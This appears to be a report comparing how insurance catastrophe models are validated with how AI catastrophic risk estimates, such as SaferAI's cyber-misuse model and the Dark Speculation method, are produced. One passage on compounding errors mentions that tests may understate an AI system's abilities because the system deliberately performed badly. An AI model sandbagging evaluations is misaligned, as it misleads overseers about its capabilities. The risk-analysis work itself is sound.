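# Validating AI Catastrophic Risk Estimates: Lessons from the Regulation of Insurance Catastrophe Models

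## How an insurance catastrophe model produces a loss estimate

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often disasters of each size occur and what losses they cause. Insurers use these models to price cover against hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and wildfires, which happen too rarely for an insurer to work out their average cost from its own claims. A few companies, known as vendors, build the models and license them to insurers, and the models' estimates often differ. Some public bodies examine the models before insurers may use them to set prices. The best known is the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (the Florida Commission). Insurers have worked for more than thirty years with conflicting estimates and hardly any events to check them against, and anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence is in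 a similar position.

### Why insurers stopped relying on past claims

For house fires or car accidents, recent claims adjusted for inflation are a fairly good guide to next year's claims. This method fails for hurricanes. In *Catastrophe Ratemaking Revisited*, the consulting actuaries Walters and Morin ask whether a state whose last severe hurricane came in 1954 should expect one every forty years, and how to account for the worse storms of the 1930s, before homeowners policies existed. They also ask whether the same storm would hit the same property now that so many people have moved to the coast. Old claims can't answer that last question because they record only damage to buildings that were in the storm's path at the time.

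Before 1992, American insurers relied mostly on rules of thumb. According to *The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle, 2013), a dissertation on Florida's hurricane insurance, actuaries in the 1970s advised averaging at least twenty years of windstorm losses, compared with the usual five for the rest of a homeowners policy. Twenty years was still short, and the 1970s and 1980s were quiet. Insurers had once stuck pins in maps to track how much property they covered in one place, but most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s, according to Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the vendor AIR. By 1992, companies were estimating their possible catastrophe losses from the premiums they collected, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). An insurer that charged too little for hurricanes would therefore also underestimate how much a hurricane could cost it.

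Karen Clark, who founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, was already using another method, which simulated hurricanes on a computer. She later told Business Insurance, a trade magazine, that people in the industry thought the worst case was about $7 billion, while the first hurricane model produced loss estimates of up to $60 billion. She added that some companies used the models even then but didn't really believe the numbers.

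Hurricane Andrew made landfall south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated the insured loss at about $13 billion. Early industry projections were in the mid-single-digit billions, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). The final insured loss was $15.5 billion. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) counts nine insurers that failed as a direct result, and a tenth that failed because of the levy Florida charged surviving insurers to pay the failed ones' claims. (Other counts range from 11 to 16, and the highest covers all of 1992 and 1993.) Eight of the nine were small Florida companies, each with between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of surplus capital.

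AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew won the industry over to modeling, but it was weaker evidence for the model than its influence suggests. AIR already knew where the storm had struck and how strong it was, so the estimate tested the model's assumptions about buildings and damage, but not about how often such storms occur. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers*, was emphatic that Andrew "was not a rare event" and that insurers should expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years on average. One storm could neither confirm nor refute this. Clark based the argument partly on Andrew being a Category 4 hurricane, about as intense as Hurricane Hugo in 1989, but the National Hurricane Center later reclassified Andrew as Category 5.

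### The four parts of a model

Models of different perils share the same main parts, which are, in order of calculation, simulated events, exposure, vulnerability and policy terms. Descriptions of this layout vary slightly. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) treats exposure as a user input. Heitfield's Federal Reserve staff paper, *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (2026), combines the storms and their local winds in one "hazard module".

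All the Florida hurricane models start from the same federal database of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s. To simulate storms, the modeler fits a probability distribution to each of their features, such as forward speed or the distance from the center to the strongest winds. Walters and Morin describe that distance for South Florida with a normal distribution that has a mean of 16.84 and a standard deviation of 10.567. This distribution would give a negative distance about once in eighteen draws, so the modeler has to decide where to cut it off, which is one of many such small decisions in a model.

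The computer then draws combinations of these features to build a catalog of storms, each with a path, a strength and a probability. Walters and Morin want the catalog to contain more than 5,000 storms. It should include storms that nobody has seen, such as a Category 5 hurricane striking Maine, if one is possible. For each storm, the model calculates the peak wind at every place in the storm's path. A flood model calculates the depth of water.

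The **exposure** data describe the insured property, including each building's location, replacement cost, age and construction material. The insurer supplies these data, so errors in them can make the loss estimate wrong even if the vendor's model is flawless. A catastrophe modeler writing in Insurance Journal in 2026 reports still seeing portfolios with outdated values and with buildings in the wrong construction class.

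The **vulnerability** part of the model turns wind or water into damage. It mainly uses the mean damage ratio, the average share of a building's value that a given wind speed or water depth destroys. It also allows a spread around each average, since the same wind may damage two similar houses quite differently. Vendors base these ratios on engineering studies, past claims and expert judgment, and Heitfield finds that they mix the three in different proportions. Ratios for soundly built houses would have understated the losses from Hurricane Andrew. Weinkle reports that shoddy construction in the 1980s made those losses 25 to 40 percent greater than people generally expected.

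**Policy terms.** The last part of the model works out who pays. Suppose a homeowner insures a house for $200,000 with a 2 percent deductible, so the owner pays the first $4,000 of any loss. If a storm does 10 percent damage, the loss is $20,000 and the insurer pays $16,000. If it does 2 percent damage, the insurer pays nothing. Because the insurer's payment is not proportional to the damage, the model has to apply the terms to each property in each storm rather than to the average damage. It applies upper limits and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) in the same way.

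Walters and Morin combine the pieces for one ZIP code in a short formula:

Expected annual loss = *F* × Σ (*P* × *E* × *D*)

*F* is the number of hurricane landfalls per year, about 1.3 for the whole United States. *P* is the probability that a hurricane that makes landfall is this storm from the catalog. *E* is the value of the exposed property, and *D* is the fraction of that value that becomes insured loss in this storm. The sum runs over every storm in the catalog.

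### A worked example

An imaginary insurer has a catalog of only five storms, at most one of which can happen in any year. The table combines *F* and *P* into one yearly frequency for each storm, and *E* and *D* into one loss.

| Storm | Yearly frequency | Loss ($ million) | Frequency × loss ($ million) | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
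| A | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.2% | 500 |
| B | 0.003 | 600 | 1.8 | 0.5% | 200 |
| C | 0.005 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| D | 0.020 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.0% | 33 |
| E | 0.070 | 20 | 1.4 | 10.0% | 10 |

The *average annual loss* is the mean loss per year across all simulated years. The fourth column adds up to $8.7 million, so the insurer has to collect that much every year just to break even on hurricanes in the long run.

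The *exceedance curve* gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability that losses exceed it. To get it, add the frequencies from the top down. Only storm A costs as much as $1,000 million, so the chance of a loss that large is 0.2 percent. Storms A and B both cost at least $600 million, which makes 0.5 percent, and so on down the fifth column. The *return period* is one divided by that probability. (Strictly, the table shows the chance of reaching a loss and not of exceeding it. With thousands of storms in the catalog the difference vanishes.)

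The 100-year loss is therefore $300 million. Insurers call a loss read off the curve this way a *probable maximum loss*, but the name is misleading because storm A would cost more than three times as much. The term "100-year" is also misleading, because the chance of at least one loss of $300 million or more over a thirty-year mortgage is 26 percent.

The table also shows why the old method failed. An insurer that averaged twenty years of claims would have an 82 percent chance of seeing none of storms A, B and C, which together account for 61 percent of the average annual loss.

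Suppose storm A comes once in 250 years, not once in 500 as the modeler assumed. The average annual loss rises to $10.7 million, or 23 percent more. A century without storm A has a probability of 82 percent if the storm comes once in 500 years and 67 percent if it comes once in 250, so even a perfect hundred-year record with no such storm would barely favor either frequency. If the modeler's frequency is right but the storm would cost twice as much, the average annual loss again rises to $10.7 million. The 100-year loss stays the same in that case, because it does not depend on how bad the worse storms are.

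Lecomte and Gahagan report figures for a Florida insurer of last resort that the legislature set up after Hurricane Andrew. In the fall of 1996 it had nearly 937,000 policies and a 100-year probable maximum loss of $4.8 billion. By February 1998, after private companies had taken over many of its policies, it had 372,000 left and a 100-year loss of $2.75 billion. The number of policies had fallen by 60 percent but the loss by only 43 percent, probably in part because nearly three quarters of the remaining policies were in three counties at the southern end of the state, the part Andrew had hit.

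### Who builds the models and who uses them

Six hurricane models have met the 2023 standards of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (*Hurricane Standards Report of Activities*, 2025). Five come from the companies Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), Impact Forecasting, Karen Clark & Company, Moody's and Verisk (formerly AIR). Researchers at Florida International University built the sixth, a public model that regulators use when they review rate filings, in which insurers justify their prices.

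Insurers use the models to decide which houses to cover and what to charge. Reinsurers, credit rating agencies and investors run them as well, and what they conclude affects how much an insurer pays for reinsurance and capital. Rollins (2008), in *The Changing Regulatory Environment for Catastrophe Models*, shows where the model's output enters the price of a policy:

Premium = (expected losses + cost of capital + fixed costs) ÷ (1 − commissions − taxes − profit)

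The last three terms are shares of the premium. The average annual loss goes into expected losses. The probable maximum loss goes into the cost of capital, because the insurer uses it to work out how much money it must be able to call on after a bad storm, whether from its own funds or from reinsurers. The cost of capital can easily be the larger of the two. If the imaginary insurer above pays 5 percent a year for the right to call on $300 million, it pays $15 million a year, compared with an average annual loss of $8.7 million. According to Rollins, the two together make up well over half of the premium in many high-risk areas. State regulators also use the probable maximum loss as an input to the formula that tests whether an insurer holds enough capital.

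Vendors keep a model's code secret because they spend millions of dollars developing the model and earn their income by licensing it, and a competitor who could read the code could copy it. Outsiders who examine a model have had to agree not to pass on what they learn, according to the Florida Senate's *Review of Alternatives to Property and Casualty Insurance Rate Regulation in Florida* (2000). Insurers can change some settings, such as whether to allow for the jump in building costs after a disaster, but they cannot alter most of the workings, so a homeowner's premium may depend heavily on a calculation that the insurer did not make.

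### Why Florida began to review the models

After Hurricane Andrew, insurers asked Florida for large rate increases and cited modeled losses to justify them. Tom Gallagher, the state's elected insurance commissioner, refused. He reportedly told the companies that homeowners should not pay all at once for the industry's past mistakes, and that he would make insurers "crawl back up the hill to profitability" over several years. Many insurers tried to leave the state instead. Lecomte and Gahagan cite a state list from early 1993 showing that 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies. The state responded by restricting cancellations.

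According to Rollins, regulators at first wanted to ban the models from rate filings. They reasonably objected that nobody can judge the reliability of a figure whose assumptions are hidden, and that the models differed widely, with 100-year loss estimates ranging from $23 billion to $83 billion. Florida Senate staff were still reporting this objection in 2000. Insurers could fairly answer that the alternative was the claims-based method that had just failed. A ban would also not have stopped reinsurers and investors from relying on the models.

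In 1995 the legislature decided to have the models reviewed rather than prohibit them, and created the Florida Commission, a panel of experts independent of both the industry and the insurance department. Under the current statute, rates must be "neither excessive nor inadequate", which requires reliable projections of hurricane losses. An excessive rate overcharges homeowners, and an inadequate one may leave them with an insurer that cannot pay. The statute also directs the panel to resolve "conflicts among actuarial professionals". By December 1997 the panel had accepted the three main models of the time.

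The legal weight of its findings took longer to settle. The 1995 act made them binding on the insurance department, with some exceptions. A year later the legislature reduced them to "admissible and relevant" evidence. Today the law requires insurers to use accepted methods in their rate filings and forbids them to adjust the results.

A panel can examine the storm catalog, the damage ratios and the code, but checking an estimate of the 100-year loss against actual losses would take several centuries. The panel and the people who use the estimate to set prices or decide how much capital to hold therefore need another way to judge it.

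## How estimates of AI catastrophic risk are produced

Hurricane modelers begin with a record of storms that goes back to the 1850s. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no such record, because no AI catastrophe has happened. As of late 2026, they work in three main ways. Some ask experts or forecasters directly for a probability. Others build scenario models, which break a harm into steps and assign a number to each. AI developers also publish risk reports on their own systems, which often give a rating such as "low" instead of a probability.

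### Asking people for a probability

A typical question is how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Survey respondents answer once, while participants in forecasting tournaments read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Even so, the final estimates of different groups in these tournaments have differed widely.

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 percent has done the whole calculation in their head, and two forecasters can reach that number in different ways. One may see a 50 percent chance that developers lose control of a powerful system and a 10 percent chance that disaster follows if they do. Another may put those chances at 10 percent and 50 percent. If developers did lose control of such a system, the first forecaster should move to 10 percent and the second to 50 percent, but nobody could have predicted this difference from their original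 answers.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to break a harm into steps, but they concede that a single judgment can account for routes to the harm that a modeler's list will miss. An expert judging whether a government's hackers could get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often such hackers succeed, by whatever route.

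### Developers' ratings

Developers mostly work from safety frameworks. As Murray and colleagues described the practice in late 2025, a developer defines a level of dangerous ability, assigns safeguards to it and tests whether each system has reached it. The tests measure what the system can do, but not how many people would misuse it, whom they would attack or how much damage they would cause, so the developer can't work out how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

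A risk report goes further when it rates the risk itself, and some laws now require developers to assess that risk. But a rating of "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and an insurer covering the same loss would need to charge ten thousand times as much at the higher probability. Aviation regulators are more exact. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

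A developer could fairly reply that nobody knows enough to give an exact figure. Wisakanto and other researchers have suggested a compromise in which each likelihood level stands for a defined range of odds, and the ranges span orders of magnitude. Events could at least prove such a rating wrong, while a rating of "low" with no range attached is hard to disprove.

### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

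The method that Murray and colleagues propose has six steps. Malcolm Murray and most of the other authors work at SaferAI, a research organization. In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to cyberattacks. Their basic formula resembles the one for hurricanes:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

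**Choosing scenarios.** Modelers combine types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, this gave 560 combinations. The modelers dropped the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favored attacks that were already common and that AI would probably make easier. They kept nine, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. They admit that this choice leans toward familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds will be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but poor for catastrophes, where unfamiliar attacks may matter most.

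To estimate each attack's probability of success, the authors split it into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. The authors leave out any stage that an attacker could skip and any whose failure they have already counted elsewhere.

**Estimating the risk without AI.** In one of the nine scenarios, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues start from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, and narrow these down to 10 gangs by size, target and technique. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and repairs. Multiplying these figures gives losses of $102 million a year.

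These inputs are less certain than the arithmetic makes them appear. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two higher estimates assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed. Using the paper's own success rate of 6.4 percent would raise them to roughly 550 and 625.

One useful comparison was made with outside data. The gangs' ransom income, scaled up to all such criminals, came to about $600 million a year, while the analytics firm Chainalysis had reported $813 million in ransom payments worldwide for 2024. This supports the ransom part of the model, but four fifths of the modeled damage is the cost of recovery.

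Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified and supported with made-up reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This small trial suggests that a specialist can spot planted errors, but it can't show that the other nine figures were right.

**Finding indicators of what AI can do.** The next step is to find measurements of an AI system that bear on these factors. The modelers in this study chose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because anyone can rerun them cheaply on each new system. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date. The modelers used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.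 Neither benchmark has much to do with negotiating a ransom, but they used Cybench for that stage because its cryptography tasks may indicate how well an attacker can encrypt a victim's files.

The method also requires a single "hardest task" that a system can solve, with the tasks ranked by difficulty, but real systems solve tasks out of order. The best available result for BountyBench was a system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the 15th brings the total to 120, which is more than 113. The method therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of them.

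**Asking experts how much AI would help.** Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They estimated how likely a gang using an AI would be to complete a given stage of the attack, given the hardest task the AI could solve. For each factor and each of five levels of task difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

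The experts' reasons are at least as interesting as their numbers. On whether AI would create more ransomware gangs, some pointed out that technical skill was not the main barrier. The ransomware maker LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. But the process is fallible. One expert gave a figure that was only a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

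Fifty sets of estimates per expert was a lot of work for one scenario, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight and told it to answer as five different security specialists. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

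The last step combines the experts' estimates. It turns each expert's ranges into probability distributions. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution for the total.

For ransomware gangs that use AI, the language model's estimates give a most likely total of $103 million a year, with a range from $8.8 million (5th percentile) to $1.75 billion (95th percentile). If the AI can solve practically every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total rises to $196 million and the 95th percentile to $2.9 billion. The first set of figures describes the systems of October 2025. AI has improved a great deal since, so the second set is probably more relevant now.

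AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the figure for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but the authors attribute this partly to their method. The language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those they had used for attacks without AI, which pulled the average down. The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

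The wide range describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, which corresponds to an insurer's average annual loss. It does not show how large losses could be in an unusually bad year, so it cannot be used to estimate a 100-year loss. Murray and colleagues say that rare, very costly attacks probably contribute much of the expected harm, and that modelers should treat them separately. The ransomware scenario currently has about 128 successful attacks a year at $0.8 million each, which resembles the frequent, smaller losses from house fires more than the rare, large losses from hurricanes.

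### Dark Speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the disasters that a method like this leaves out. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Hurricane modelers simulate storms that have never happened by recombining features of known storms, but nobody has a comparable list of features for AI catastrophes.

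The precedent is a questionnaire from the US government's terrorism insurance program. One edition describes a car bomb that goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive cesium over the city. The government gives the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asks insurers to estimate their losses.

Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating AI catastrophic risk one scenario at a time. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who judge risks for insurers, estimates its yearly probability and its cost. The agency adds the result to the estimates for earlier scenarios and for events that have happened, publishes the new total and writes another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues call the total the "process-knowable risk estimate". In its simplest form, it is the sum of frequency times cost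 over every observed or imagined catastrophe.

Suppose the writers come up with a disaster that the underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $100 billion, which adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who does not speculate systematically might have had a 20 percent chance of thinking of it, so that analyst's estimate would leave out $400 million on average. The paper proves a general version of this, but only by assuming that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they estimate that the disaster happens once in 200 years and the true rate is once in 20,000, an analyst who never thought of it is closer to the true expected yearly loss.

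The main reason given for keeping writers and underwriters apart is the danger of exaggeration. A writer's job is to make a disaster vivid, while an underwriter can judge the story coldly and decide that it will almost never happen. In the model, the separation helps if underwriters' errors in judging frequency shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. The opposite seems equally plausible, since the biggest disasters have the fewest precedents.

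The terrorism questionnaire is also only a partial precedent, because it asks insurers how much they would lose but not how likely the bomb is. They can work out the losses from the buildings and workers they cover near that corner in Atlanta. The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to happen exactly as described, so underwriters have to decide how many similar attacks it represents. In a hurricane catalog, each storm represents a range of similar storms, and the frequencies have to add up to roughly the yearly number of landfalls in the historical record. A collection of AI scenarios has no such total to match, and two scenarios may overlap, in which case adding their probabilities counts the same risk twice.

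The process can stop when another round is no longer worth the effort. The benefits include better estimates and ideas for prevention, because a story with a clear turning point shows where somebody could have stepped in. However, no number of rounds will reveal how much remains unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues note that an analyst who has speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate how much is left.

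### Where each method is weakest

The four parts of a catastrophe model are simulated events, exposure, vulnerability and policy terms. Estimates of AI risk don't involve insurance policies, but each needs some rule about which harms count.

| Part | Direct forecasts | Developers' ratings | Cyber scenario models | Dark Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events and their frequency | In the forecaster's head | Dangerous abilities, usually without frequencies | Nine types of attack; attackers × attempts | Written scenarios; underwriters' yearly probabilities |
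| Exposure | In the forecaster's head | Often missing | A typical victim | People and places in the story |
| Vulnerability | In the forecaster's head | Tests of abilities and safeguards | Chance of success and damage per attack | Underwriters' loss estimates |
| Which harms count | Wording of the question | The developer's definition | Economic damage in dollars | Chosen by the agency |
| Weakest part | Impossible to tell | Frequency | Vulnerability | Frequency |

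Vulnerability is the weakest part of the cyber models because it depends on how much one can infer about real attacks from a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link the two, so they ask experts, but a hurricane modeler can compare damage ratios with insurance claims after every storm. The frequency estimates in the cyber models are rough, but they are based on records of real crimes. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a scenario model's frequency estimate would be as weak as the one in Dark Speculation.

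### How errors compound

Any method that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps also multiplies their errors. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an estimated probability of 25 percent. The chance of all five is then about 1 in 1,000. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, from about 8 to 75 percent, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction.

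If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Five errors of a factor of 3 therefore give an overall factor of 3 to the power √5, or about 12, and the answer lies roughly between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 90. If all five errors are in the same direction, the overall factor is 3 to the power 5, or 243, and the range runs from 1 in 250,000 to almost 1 in 4.

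The ransomware scenario has nine uncertain stages before the ransom demand. These are the values without AI:

| Stage | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
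| Keep control of the malware | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **All nine multiplied** | **0.1%** | **6.4%** | **43%** |

If the errors at each stage are independent, the overall probability would lie roughly between 1 and 14 percent. If the stages are all at their low ends or all at their high ends, the range widens to 0.1 to 43 percent.

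The truth is probably somewhere in between. An expert who overrates hackers at one stage is likely to overrate them at the next. The simulation accounts for this by drawing all its values from one expert at a time, but it can't account for mistakes that all the experts share. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because the system deliberately did badly. Every estimate that relies on those tests would then be too low, in all nine scenarios.

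In reality, the factors can also depend on one another. If AI makes attacks easier, more criminals will probably try. Suppose there are equal chances of having 5 gangs with a 2 percent success rate and 15 gangs with a 10 percent success rate. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, the average is 160 successful attacks a year. A modeler who averages the two factors first will multiply 10 gangs by 200 attempts and a 6 percent success rate, and get only 120. The paper says its model does not include this link.

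Splitting an estimate into more steps does not necessarily make it more certain. If an expert knows a step to within a factor of 3, splitting it in two helps only if the expert knows each half to within a factor of about 2.2. If the estimates of both halves are likely to err in the same direction, the expert needs to know each half to within a factor of 1.7.

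## Comparing rival estimates and explaining why they differ

One hurricane model may give a higher loss than another because its makers expect stronger storms, or only because someone included storm surge in one model run and not the other. Anyone comparing two estimates must therefore first check that they measure the same thing. Florida and Texas do this regularly with hurricane models, and the organizers of forecasting tournaments have tried it with AI risk.

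### Making the models answer one question

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology gives every vendor the same file of insured homes, drawn from data that insurers report to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state reinsurer. Each vendor runs its model on this file and reports the results on the same forms. Moody's RMS's *North Atlantic Hurricane Models* (2023), the submission of one large vendor, has 29 forms. Four of them are especially useful for finding out why models disagree.

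| Form | What the vendor reports | What the form can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| M-1 | How many hurricanes a year strike each stretch of coast | Disagreement about frequency |
| V-1 | Damage from a made-up storm whose winds the Commission specifies | Disagreement about vulnerability |
| A-2 | Statewide losses if each past hurricane struck today's homes | Disagreement about winds and vulnerability, but not frequency |
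| A-8 | Probable maximum loss for Florida at set return periods | The combined effect of every disagreement |

Suppose two vendors report similar hurricane frequencies and similar damage from the made-up storm, but one has a much higher 100-year loss. They probably disagree about how strong the storms are when they arrive, or how quickly the winds weaken inland. Outsiders can't always trace the cause further, because vendors file three of the forms as trade secrets, and two of those contain damage ratios. Standard forms also help only if vendors fill them in correctly. Verisk had to redo four forms after using the wrong set of historical storms, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025).

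The comparison is easier to follow in Texas. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) is the insurer of last resort for wind and hail on the coast. State law requires it to publish its model settings and results, and it even posts the vendors' storm-by-storm files (TWIA, 2026). For 2026, it ran four models on the same 292,858 buildings, with a total insured value of $152 billion. According to TWIA's *2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* (2026), all four models used long-term average hurricane frequencies, left out storm surge and allowed for the jump in building costs after a hurricane.

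Comparing estimates made with different settings can understate the gap between models. The vendors also offer a "near-term" frequency for roughly the next five years, which raises RMS's average annual loss for TWIA from $374 million to $413 million. Verisk's long-term figure of $465 million is 24 percent higher than RMS's long-term figure, but only 13 percent higher than its near-term figure.

Even so, some mismatches remain. TWIA lists more than half of its buildings as having brick, stone or veneer walls. Verisk's program codes these separately from ordinary frame houses, while the other three programs use one code for both. RMS's program is the only one that can't add the jump in building costs to thunderstorm losses. TWIA can't remove these differences without changing the vendors' software.

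### How far four models disagree about Texas

The next table shows the long-term results in billions of dollars, from TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026). They cover hurricanes and severe thunderstorms.

| | Verisk | RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 0.465 | 0.374 | 0.323 | 0.296 | 1.57 |
| 20-year loss | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
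| 50-year loss | 4.65 | 3.86 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| 100-year loss | 7.75 | 6.33 | 5.39 | 5.40 | 1.44 |
| 250-year loss | 12.25 | 10.53 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 1.40 |
| 1,000-year loss | 21.89 | 20.22 | 15.45 | 13.94 | 1.57 |

Gaps of this size are not unusual. Insurance Journal (2024) cites experts who say models have often differed by as much as 50 percent.

The factor of 1.44 compares losses at a fixed probability. The gap is wider when one compares probabilities at a fixed loss. Verisk's 100-year loss is $7.75 billion. In Cotality's model, that loss falls between the 100-year and 250-year losses and has a return period of about 200 years. A loss of that size is therefore about twice as likely in Verisk's model. Estimates of AI risk are usually probabilities of a fixed harm, so the factor of 2 is the more relevant comparison.

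The choice of model could determine whether TWIA's customers pay more or less. *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (Murphy, 2026) puts expected hurricane losses at 44.6 percent of residential premiums with Verisk's model, 40.2 percent with RMS's, 34.5 percent with Impact Forecasting's and 31.9 percent with Cotality's. The average of the four implies that TWIA's rates are 6 percent too high. The same calculation, with all other costs unchanged, gives a rate increase of about 4 percent using Verisk's model alone and a cut of about 15 percent using Cotality's alone.

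Murphy also calculates the share without any of the models, from 60 years of insurance claims and 175 years of hurricane counts, and gets 32.7 percent. This figure is probably too low for TWIA, because the claims come from the whole insurance industry on the Texas coast and, as Murphy points out, TWIA tends to end up with the riskier houses. The figure therefore doesn't show that Cotality's model is the most accurate.

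Comparing the models' storm catalogs can also mislead. Among storms of Category 1 or above, 45 percent in RMS's catalog are Category 3 or stronger, compared with 32 percent in Verisk's, yet RMS estimates lower losses. These percentages count each storm once, regardless of how often the modeler expects it to occur. RMS assigns every storm its own yearly rate, so its catalog can include many strong storms that are each very rare.

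New versions do not necessarily bring the models closer together. A year earlier, the highest average annual loss was only 31 percent above the lowest. Verisk and Cotality then released new versions, and Verisk's figure rose by 20 percent while Cotality's rose by less than half a percent. Impact Forecasting kept the same version, and its figure rose by 9 percent as TWIA insured more property. The gap between the highest and lowest figures grew to 57 percent.

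### Flood models that seem to agree, and one that doesn't

*Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) compares seven flood models with one another and, where possible, with claims paid by the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal flood insurer. It divides average annual loss by the amount of coverage so that portfolios of different sizes are comparable. After adjustment for inflation and growth, the program's claims from 1978 to 2024 came to $1.74 a year per $1,000 of coverage. Estimates from the three models that the program uses (KatRisk, Verisk and RMS) averaged $1.80, within 4 percent of the claims figure.

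That close match depends on two choices. The worst year in the record was roughly a 150-year event, so Dusseau and colleagues left out modeled losses beyond that level. This is fair, but the comparison then doesn't test the models on the worst floods. With those floods included, the models' average is $2.63, or 51 percent above the claims. The other choice is the starting year. Claims since 2000 have averaged $2.37, and the $1.80 is 24 percent below that.

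For Florida, most of the models gave similar figures per $1,000 of coverage: $1.81 for the public model from Florida's universities, $2.20 for Aon's Impact Forecasting, $2.26 for Verisk and $2.75 for KatRisk. Karen Clark & Company's figure was $0.17, about one-thirteenth of Verisk's. Dusseau and colleagues conclude that this figure appears to be an underestimate and point to the model's damage assumptions, under which fifteen feet of inland flooding destroys 57 percent of a building's value, compared with 72 percent in the public model and 74 percent in Aon's.

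But this is a factor of only 1.3, far short of the factor of 13 to be explained. Unless the damage assumptions differ far more in shallow water, most of the gap must have another cause. One possible cause is that the model spreads storm surge over the land as if filling a bathtub, while the public model and Aon's simulate the flow. Another is that Karen Clark & Company, Aon and the public model's developers each built their own list of insured homes. Dusseau and colleagues consider the lists comparable because they all draw on the federal program's policies. But a list with more houses on high ground would have a lower average loss, so part of the gap may arise because the models estimate losses for different sets of homes.

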